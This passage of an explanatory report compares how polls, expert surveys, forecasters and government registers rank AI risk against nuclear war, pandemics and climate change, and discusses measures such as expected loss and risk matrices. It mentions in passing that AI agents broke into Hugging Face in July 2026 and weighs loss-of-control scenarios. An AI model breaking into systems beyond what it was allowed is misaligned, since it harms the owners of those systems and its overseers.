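| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

The 11-point gap between the two national polls is probably too large to be due to chance, but the samples and answer options may have differed. Both polls used a one-sided statement, which may have raised agreement. Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and 58% supported it, but that question was just as one-sided.

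The Harvard figures come from people who had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the paper about the survey. So many people already agreed that few could move from disagreement to agreement, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should give the answer the speaker wanted. The survey did not ask how much priority pandemics or nuclear war deserved, so it can't show whether greater concern about AI reduced concern about them.

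A person can agree that AI should be a global priority "alongside" nuclear war without spending less on arms control or worrying more about AI. In the June 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed that AI should be a global priority, but 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about its negative effects in their daily lives.

People who disagreed with the CAIS statement often objected only to its grouping of AI with other threats, not to its warning about AI. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed, and their comments were sorted by theme. A comment could fall under several themes.

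| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who mentioned other priorities objected directly to the comparison. One wrote that it was "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Some thought AI carried real risks but not on the scale of a war or pandemic, and might well have agreed with a statement that mentioned AI alone. David Moss, who wrote up the results, notes that people could read "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that it should be one of many risks that governments work on.

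The comparison may therefore have helped the signatories get attention but lost them some agreement. The loss looks small, because only about 123 people, or one in nine participants, mentioned other priorities, and some of them would probably have disagreed anyway. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, so they may give explanations they thought of afterwards.

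Climate change came up often in these comments, even though the statement doesn't mention it. Respondents below the median age were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of those comments concerned the climate. One reader of the post thought leaving out climate change was the statement's biggest mistake, because it seemed to ignore an obvious danger. Another guessed that including it would have put off people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would think it diminished the climate. Nobody in the discussion had any data, and a simple experiment comparing the statement with and without climate change would help settle the argument.

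### Which warnings make people act

People's worry about a threat can also differ from their willingness to act on it. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans and reported the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

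Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Weapons came next, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and his colleagues give several reasons for how people react to AI. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast compounding growth is, and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms explain the reactions.

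The test has other limits. Three messages can't cover everything that might be said about extinction, and one badly received message was enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme. Participants also predicted what would move them, rather than taking an action such as signing a petition. Because they had to choose among the messages, one about extinction could score low and still persuade many people who saw it alone.

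Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they had an interest in finding messages that work. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so this interest is no reason to expect a bias against messages about extinction. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but they accept that such campaigns might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

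Most Americans said in the autumn 2026 polls that they were worried AI could threaten humanity. This is compatible with the message test, because people can be worried about a threat without being strongly motivated by it. The researchers reported that about 60% of people were already concerned about losing control of AI in 2025, when messages about extinction did worst. The order in the ABC News poll of October 2026 also looks similar to the message test's, with many more people seeing a high risk of lost jobs than of extinction.

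The message test may be out of date in one respect, because the researchers ran it nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and they argue that people respond to things that have happened. A message about that break-in might now work better than the abstract warnings they tested, because it describes a loss of control without requiring anyone to imagine the end of the world.

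## How do experts rank AI, and does the time horizon matter?

In two large surveys, people who assess risks as part of their work ranked AI well above its usual place in public polls when considering the next five or ten years. For the next two years, respondents to one of the surveys ranked it close to the bottom.

### Thirtieth over two years, fifth over ten

The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) presents the latest survey of global dangers by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders. The Forum received 1,564 responses from its network between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. Of those respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and 10% each in government and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America. Few of them can have been AI specialists, so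 "expert" here mostly means an experienced professional whose field may be trade, health or finance.

Respondents estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. One risk was "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum defined as intended or unintended harm from advances in AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The table shows its rank alongside those of the main war, disease and environmental risks.

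| Risk | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5 | 12 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs | 1 | 19 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
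| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |

Over ten years, these respondents put AI ahead of armed conflict, weapons of mass destruction and disease. But the American public has put nuclear war far ahead of AI in every survey that asked people to choose between them.

Many respondents seem to have discounted unlikely events, judging by the low rank of weapons. The Forum did not ask about likelihood separately, so a respondent who thought a risk disastrous but improbable had to decide whether to give it a 7 or a 2. A nuclear war would do more harm than almost anything else on the list, so weapons would surely have ranked near the top if everyone had scored impact alone. The item also covers accidents at laboratories and chemical plants, which may have lowered its score. Still, the scores seem closer to a rough measure of expected loss than to severity.

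AI climbed 25 places between the two lists, more than any other risk, and its average score rose from 3.50 to 5.28. Rankings exaggerate small differences in score. For example, geoeconomic confrontation ranked 14 places below AI on the ten-year list but averaged 4.57, only about 0.7 points less. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places, and its score rose more than AI's. Respondents therefore treated AI much like the slower environmental dangers, as something that will do most of its harm later.

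Almost every risk got a higher score over ten years than over two. Only geoeconomic confrontation's score fell, which is odd if "over ten years" means the whole decade, because any harm in the first two years also falls within the ten. Respondents probably pictured the world around 2028 and then around 2036. If so, the jump in AI's score means they expected it to be doing much more harm in 2036 than in 2028, not just that a disaster has more time to happen in ten years than in two.

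The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons why AI ranks low over two years. Respondents may have thought the danger was still distant, or they may have counted it under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second reason is plausible, since someone worried about fake videos could give misinformation a high score. But distance probably explains more of AI's rise to fifth place over ten years, because AI overlaps with misinformation on that horizon too.

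A respondent could give AI a high score without expecting a catastrophe, because the Forum counts as a global risk anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. The Forum's chapter on AI is mainly about unemployment, the loss of purpose among people without work, and mistakes by military systems, and it mentions people handing control of much of society to AI only as an extreme scenario. Respondents were also less pessimistic about technology than about the other four categories. For the next ten years, 18% expected a calm or stable technological outlook, the highest share for any category, while nearly three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy environmental one.

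In the same survey, AI came eighth when respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Four percent picked AI, more than picked inequality or cyber insecurity. AI ranked higher for the coming year than for the next two, but the two questions count opinions differently. When everyone had a single choice, about 50 people were enough to put AI eighth. In the two-year ranking, their scores were averaged with those of hundreds of others who gave AI a 2 or a 3.

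A separate Forum survey asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries and in the top five in 20. Some business leaders therefore worry about AI even over a two-year horizon, though it fell outside the top five in most countries.

All these answers date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If that incident has changed expert opinion, the change should be easiest to see in the two-year ranking.

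### First among AXA's experts

AI came first in the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), which covers the next five to ten years. Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and territories and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries for AXA. Each person chose and ranked five of 20 risks by potential impact, according to *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), an article in the French magazine L'ADN.

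Among the experts, "AI and big data" rose from fourth place to first, and climate change fell to second. Among the public, AI rose from seventh to second, but climate change remained first in every generation.

L'ADN reports that 89% of the 4,345 experts worked for AXA and that the rest came from its professional networks. They know a great deal about what goes wrong in the world and what it costs, but most of them share an employer, and they probably read many of the same briefings. The sample is large enough to give a precise picture of opinion in and around AXA, but it may not represent experts elsewhere.

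AXA also changed the panel and the list of risks in 2026, so L'ADN advises caution about the changes in rank. The previous edition tested 25 risks, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), and 82% of its experts worked for AXA. The 2026 list was shorter but added social fragmentation, which entered the experts' top ten. The change of panel can't explain why AI also rose among the public, but the new list might explain part of that rise, since each person could choose only five risks.

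Earlier rankings suggest that something real has also changed. Among AXA's experts, AI jumped from 14th to fourth in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and stayed there until 2026. The latest jump came before the break-in at Hugging Face, since Ipsos finished its interviews on 24 June.

Other news may have influenced the answers. AXA warned that the survey measures perceptions and pointed to conflict in the Middle East, fears of Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). Energy risks ranked fifth during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Biodiversity fell to tenth, its lowest rank ever.

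The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked biodiversity loss second over ten years. AXA's survey differs from the Forum's in both its respondents and its method. Many people could rate the loss of species 6 out of 7 for severity yet leave it off a list of their five greatest fears. AI seems to benefit from the list method, since many of AXA's respondents included it.

AI's rank also depends on how each organisation divides up environmental risks. The Forum's list has separate items for extreme weather, ecosystem collapse and changes to Earth systems, and these take the first three places. If they counted as one risk, AI would be third over ten years, behind the environment and misinformation. AXA's list has one item for climate change, with natural resources and biodiversity separate. Neither ranking of AI against "the environment" is reliable to within a place or two.

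European experts ranked AI third, behind geopolitical instability and climate change. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험"…AXA, 세계 10대 미래 위험 발표*, gives the ranking by experts worldwide: AI, climate change, geopolitical instability, cyber security, energy, social unrest, social fragmentation, financial stability, the wider economy, and natural resources and biodiversity. No pandemic or other health risk made the top ten, even with Ebola in the news.

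Brice Teinturier, a senior executive at Ipsos, stressed that climate change's fall to second does not mean people have stopped worrying about it. A fairly small share of the sample chose each of the top risks. Among people aged 65 and over, 18% put climate change first, compared with 13% of those under 45.

Few of the people who chose AI seem to have had human extinction in mind. Infobae reports that 34% of the experts who chose it, and the same share of the public, pointed to human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, with 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions. If each person gave only one main reason, the first two concerns account for more than 60% of those who chose AI. Among people under 35, jobs came first.

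Guillaume Borie, a member of AXA's management, said that large companies keep asking how to adapt their teams, who is liable when an algorithm causes damage, and how to deal with cyber threats. These are reasonable worries for an insurer's staff, but AXA's ranking, like Public First's 15-country survey, counts them together with any fear of extinction.

Only 9% of the experts who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it, while 13% of those who chose climate change thought the authorities were well prepared for that. The AI figure was 7% in 2023 and 11% in 2025, so it has changed little while AI rose to the top of the list.

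### From ranks to probabilities

Neither survey shows how likely experts think a catastrophe is, since someone could rank AI first while believing that every risk on the list is small. The best-known source for probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute also surveyed the public for the tournament and found that answers given in percentages differed enormously from answers given in odds.

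The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they explained their reasoning, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. Ezra Karger and his colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

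*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The table compares his figures with the tournament's median forecasts for the period up to 2100. In the specialists' columns, each row comes from people who work on that threat.

| Threat | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Existential catastrophe: Ord |
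|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% |

AI ranks first in every column except superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. Those estimates would make sense if they believed that a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors and that an AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity might well kill everyone.

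Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates gives a rough idea of how likely participants thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. Among superforecasters, the result was 18% for AI and about 2% for nuclear war. Among specialists, it was 25% for AI, 7% for nuclear war and 33% for engineered pathogens. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one participant's beliefs.

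Specialists ranked pathogens second for extinction but last for catastrophe, while superforecasters ranked them last for both. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 100 for engineered pathogens and about eight for AI. Specialists in general gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the danger they studied, although people often cite the tournament as evidence of a disagreement specifically about AI.

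A different group of specialists estimated each threat, so the order in the specialists' columns is less reliable than it looks. If AI specialists are simply more pessimistic than nuclear specialists, AI would come first even if both groups would have agreed on the order after discussing it. The superforecasters' columns don't have this problem, since the same people judged all three threats.

Ord warned that his numbers were rough and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be as low as 3% and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 10%, which would reverse their order. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, a hundredth of his figure for AI, so all three would stay well below both. His figures also allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce each risk, so they are lower than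 they would be if everyone ignored the dangers.

### Longer periods

The tournament's forecasts show how much AI's ranking depends on the time horizon. The median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.1% for the same dates.

If the yearly chance were constant, a 0.35% risk over the eight years to 2030 would grow to about 3.4% by 2100. The specialists' figure for 2100 was more than three times as high, because they expected the yearly danger to grow as systems became more capable. Nuclear war, which could happen in any year, will therefore probably look more serious compared with AI over a few years than over a century.

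In a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

But over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing. The thousand-year question also covered a wider set of harms, though, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' estimate might have risen by much less if the researchers had extended only the period.

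### What the first results have settled

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of its shorter-term forecasts can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had put the chance of that by then at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. Both groups had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI models reached on several standard tests.

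The result slightly favours the specialists' view of extinction risk. If AI is advancing faster than the superforecasters expected, any danger that depends on very capable systems should arrive earlier than they thought. But a forecaster can be wrong about mathematics competitions and still be right that people will keep control of AI. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were, so we can't use the scores to decide which group to believe about 2100.

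Ord returned to his estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

One reason is the shortage of past cases. Forecasters can start from the record of past pandemics and, for nuclear war, from eight decades of crises and near misses. No AI system has caused a catastrophe as the tournament defines it, so estimates of AI risk have to rest on arguments about what future systems will do.

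Such arguments have several steps, and differences in the estimates for each step multiply. Suppose extinction requires that people build systems more capable than themselves, that those systems pursue goals people don't want, that nobody manages to stop them, and that everyone dies as a result. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 41%. Someone who gives each step half that chance, 40%, arrives at less than 3%, a sixteenth of the first estimate.

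The results also depend on who takes part. People who think AI is harmless seldom build a career around its dangers, so a panel of AI risk specialists will include few of them. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ord helped found the movement. Its members may worry more because they have studied the arguments more closely, or because they spend their time among people who share their conclusions. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

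Superforecasters have a bias too. They earned the title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where predicting little change is often wise. That habit led them to underestimate AI progress, and it may also mislead them about unprecedented events.

Finally, the estimates cover different disasters. If an AI system took permanent control of the world but left most people alive, Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe, but under the tournament's definitions it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. Ord and the AI specialists could therefore have the same expectations and still give estimates of 10% and 3%.

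The same difference in definitions helps to explain the sharpest contradiction between the experts. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked three environmental risks above AI over ten years, while Ord thought AI a hundred times more dangerous than climate change over a century. The Forum's respondents would rightly give a decade of heatwaves, floods and failed harvests a high severity score, but Ord would count it only if humanity never recovered.

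## How can a war, a pandemic and an AI failure be measured on one scale?

The World Economic Forum's ranking can't be merged with Ord's because the two count different kinds of harm. A government that plans for emergencies needs a measure that works for a war, a new disease and a technology failure. The usual choices are expected loss, threshold probability and the risk matrix, which can rank the same dangers differently.

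### Three hazards in three orders

Expected loss multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. If an event could turn out in several ways, the analyst does this for each outcome and adds the results:

Expected loss = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

Each p is the chance of one outcome within a period, usually a year, and each h is the harm that outcome would do, such as the number of deaths.

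Threshold probability is the chance that harm exceeds a stated level, t:

Threshold probability = P(harm > t)

A disaster just above the level counts the same as one a thousand times larger.

Suppose hazard A has a 1% chance each year of killing 10 million people, hazard B has a 0.01% chance each year of killing 4 billion, and hazard C kills 300,000 people every year.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
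| Expected deaths a year | 100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths in a year | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Chance of more than 100 million deaths in a year | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |

A health ministry that wants to save lives next year would put C first. An emergency planner who has to prepare for sudden mass death would put A first. Someone who counts every expected death equally, even when those deaths will probably never happen, would put B first.

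The choice of death threshold can determine which hazard ranks first. A is the most likely to kill more than one million people, only B can kill more than 100 million, and C kills more than 100,000 every year.

The measures still give different rankings over a longer period. Over a century, B's expected toll is 40 million deaths, but there is a 99% chance that it kills nobody. C will kill 30 million. A has a 37% chance of never striking, and it would have to strike at least four times to kill more people than C, which has a chance of about 2%. C is therefore the most likely to kill the most people this century, although B has the highest expected toll.

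B's lead is also uncertain. B would fall behind C if its yearly chance were 1 in 14,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of a world-changing war that precisely.

A risk matrix is a grid that places each risk by a likelihood score and an impact score, often from 1 to 5. Many organisations multiply the two:

Risk score = likelihood score × impact score

This resembles expected loss, but a score is only a label for a band of probabilities or harms, so the product can mislead.

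### Four lists and no total

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for dangers as different as pesticides and leaking fuel tanks. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems by the harm that remained under existing controls, leaving out how hard or expensive it would be to reduce that harm further. The exercise became a model for comparative risk assessment.

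They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and losses of welfare such as damaged crops and buildings, and did not combine the four lists. No problem ranked high on all four or low on all four. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for both kinds of illness. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, had the opposite rankings.

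The EPA's staff often had to rely on their own judgement because they lacked data. Still, keeping four lists was more honest than combining them. A single list would have needed a rule for how many cancers equal a lost wetland, and the specialists had no scientific way to find one.

The EPA then asked its Science Advisory Board, made up of outside scientists, to review the work. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's ecologists considered how large an area each problem affected and how long nature would take to recover. They put climate change, ozone depletion, species loss and habitat destruction in the top group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. The panel on human health named some serious risks, including air pollution, but thought the data were too limited for a full ranking.

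The board also advised the EPA to give damage to ecosystems as much importance as damage to health. That is a value judgement, and it would move climate change up a combined list even if the evidence stayed the same. Separate lists would also suit AI, because a future system that took decisions away from people might rank near the top for lost freedom and near the bottom for damage to wetlands.

### The UK puts everything on one grid

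The UK government places war, disease and floods on a single grid in its National Risk Register. It published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July as the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. They then score its harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy, security and the environment, and combine the results into one impact score. Panels of outside experts challenge the scores.

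The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives examples of the bands for deaths, and the likelihood bands are the same in both editions.

| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

Each band starts about five times higher than the one before, so officials can show a train crash and a pandemic on the same page, which they could not do with an evenly spaced scale.

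A pandemic gets the top score for impact and a 4 for likelihood. In the 2025 scenario, half the UK's population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses the same figures. The figures apply if neither the government nor the public slows the disease, so they are meant for planning and are not a forecast.

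But a disaster that killed 1,001 people would also score 5 for deaths. If the scale continued past 5, with each band five times the size of the last, 840,000 deaths would score 9. The dangers in most debates about AI, war and pandemics would therefore all get the top score for deaths, even if some killed far more people than others.

The UK has a little under 1% of the world's people. If its share of the deaths from the three invented hazards were the same, A would kill more than 80,000 people there, B more than 30 million, and C about 2,500 a year. All three score 5 for deaths. C is certain to happen within five years, A has a 4.9% chance and B a 0.05% chance, so C scores 5 for likelihood, A scores 3 and B scores 1. B therefore ranks last, although it has the highest expected loss.

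B might not appear in the register, because officials leave out highly unlikely extremes. C probably wouldn't either, since the register covers sudden events, not harms that continue year after year.

The period can also affect the score. The government looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but two years ahead for terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A flood and an attack that each had a 2.5% yearly chance would therefore get different scores. The flood's chance over five years is about 12%, which scores 4, while the attack's chance over two years is just under 5%, which scores 3.

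The register also scores mainly harm to the UK, even when a disaster happens abroad. In the 2025 edition, a nuclear miscalculation that did not involve the UK or its allies scored 4 for impact, one point below a failure of the national electricity grid. That ranking may be right for a British emergency planner, but it would be absurd as a comparison of what the two disasters would do to humanity.

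### Where AI went

AI has no square of its own on this grid because the grid shows only acute risks, which are sudden events. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change is also a chronic risk, although floods and heatwaves are acute ones.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, but does not score AI against a pandemic. Officials thought the usual scoring of probability and impact worked less well for problems that are spread across society and last for decades, so they used workshops, future scenarios and maps of how the risks affect one another. The entry on AI describes biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation and a possible arms race, and links AI to cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons.

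In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition already described AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide keeps that classification, but it requires the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, make them worse.

As a result, the scores for other risks already include some of the danger from AI. The guide notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new edition includes attacks on data centres, water systems and the police, each with a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths. The scores don't show how much lower the likelihood would be without AI.

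The government's method was designed for emergencies and has no place for a danger that builds up slowly and might then become an unprecedented disaster. The missing square is therefore not evidence that the government thinks the risk from AI is small. A sudden loss of control would look more like an acute risk than a chronic one, so there is a fairly strong case for adding at least one such scenario, though officials would have to invent a likelihood for it.

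### RAND's refusal to rank

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting RAND report, covers six hazards, including AI and supervolcanoes.

For each hazard, they described the worst consequences, what anyone can say about its likelihood, and how good the evidence is. They did not rank the hazards or focus the comparison on probabilities.

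| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | Human behaviour raises it, while science may reduce the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, weak on laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
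| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcano | About one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, poor on when and where |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About one impact every 10 million years | A geological record and observations of the sky |

These entries can't all go on one scale. The supervolcano figure converts easily into a chance of about 0.7% per century, and the asteroid figure into about 0.001%. But the range for nuclear war is so wide that war could be much less likely than a supereruption or more than 100 times as likely, and there is no range for AI.

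In the worst case that Willis and colleagues describe, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. They also chart hazards as ovals, comparing the quality of the evidence with how far the effects would spread. The researchers chose the size and position of each oval by judgement rather than calculation.

Their clearest finding is that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade. The danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay the same or fall, but human activity seems to be raising the danger from the other four risks. They could not say with any confidence how much it is raising the danger from AI.

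They name four influences on these trends: the pace and nature of technological change, the weakness of global governance, the failure to advance human development, and the way the hazards affect one another. We can't tell from these trends or influences which risk is largest now, because a small risk can grow faster than a large one and still be smaller ten years later.

RAND's refusal to rank the risks is easy to defend, because a single list would have hidden the difference between an estimate based on counting craters and a guess about machines that nobody has built. But officials still have to set priorities, and without a ranking they may rely on instinct. It is probably better to give numbers where the evidence supports them and wide ranges elsewhere, then check whether the order stays the same across those ranges.

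### What the matrix gets wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

Very different risks can fall in the same square of the British grid. For example, a 5% chance of 41 deaths can share a square with a 25% chance of 200 deaths, although the first amounts to about 2 expected deaths and the second to 50.

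Multiplying the scores introduces another error, because it overrates middling risks relative to rare disasters. A risk that scores 3 for both likelihood and impact gets 9, while one that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets 5. But a 2.2% chance of 90 deaths and a 0.09% chance of 2,200 deaths, which would fit those scores, both give an expected loss of about two deaths. When each band is five times the one before, adding the scores is more accurate, and gives both risks 6.

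Cox found that risk matrices do worst when rarer hazards are also more severe, and can then be less useful than choosing at random. Catastrophes often follow that pattern. RAND estimates, for example, that an asteroid large enough to destroy a city strikes about once a century, and one large enough to cause global devastation every ten million years.

The best reply is that British emergency planners use the grid to prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, not to find the greatest danger to humanity. Such preparation may not depend on whether one risk is 25 times larger than another in the same square. The register's detailed entries also show a range of uncertainty around each risk.

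This reply defends the register, but not the use of its grid to rank AI against a world war. Some of the grid's faults would be easy to fix: extra bands above 1,000 deaths would separate a bad train crash from the destruction of a city, and the register could list expected loss next to each score. But extra bands would not fix a likelihood that somebody has guessed.

### What deaths leave out

All three measures can count any kind of harm, but analysts often count deaths because they are definite and comparable. A lasting dictatorship that used AI to watch everybody might kill very few people, so its expected loss in deaths could be close to zero.

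Adding other harms to the scale solves this only if the analyst also gives them weights. Suppose one danger would kill a million people and another, equally likely, would leave 100 million under a permanent tyranny without killing any of them. The tyranny is the greater danger for anyone who thinks a life without freedom is more than a hundredth as bad as a death. The British government scores seven areas in bands instead of stating a weight for each harm, but its rule for combining the scores still implies weights.

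Ecosystems raise the same difficulty. The scientists on the EPA's board could estimate how long a forest would take to recover, but they could not measure how many human deaths would be as bad as losing it.

Whether we count future people makes the largest difference to the comparison. Hazard B would kill about half of humanity, so an event that killed everyone would cause about twice as many deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that extinction would be far more than twice as bad, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. If he is right, a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh a large chance of almost any other disaster. AI then ranks higher, because forecasters gave it the highest extinction risk of the threats they compared.

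Other philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never having existed. Both sides could agree on every probability and death toll, so better forecasting won't settle their disagreement. An analyst can only say which view the ranking is based on, or show the ranking under both.

### No record, and too much precision

AI has no record of past catastrophes, but the record for nuclear war is also much weaker than it looks. The gap in reliability between a number for AI and a number for nuclear war is therefore smaller than it seems.

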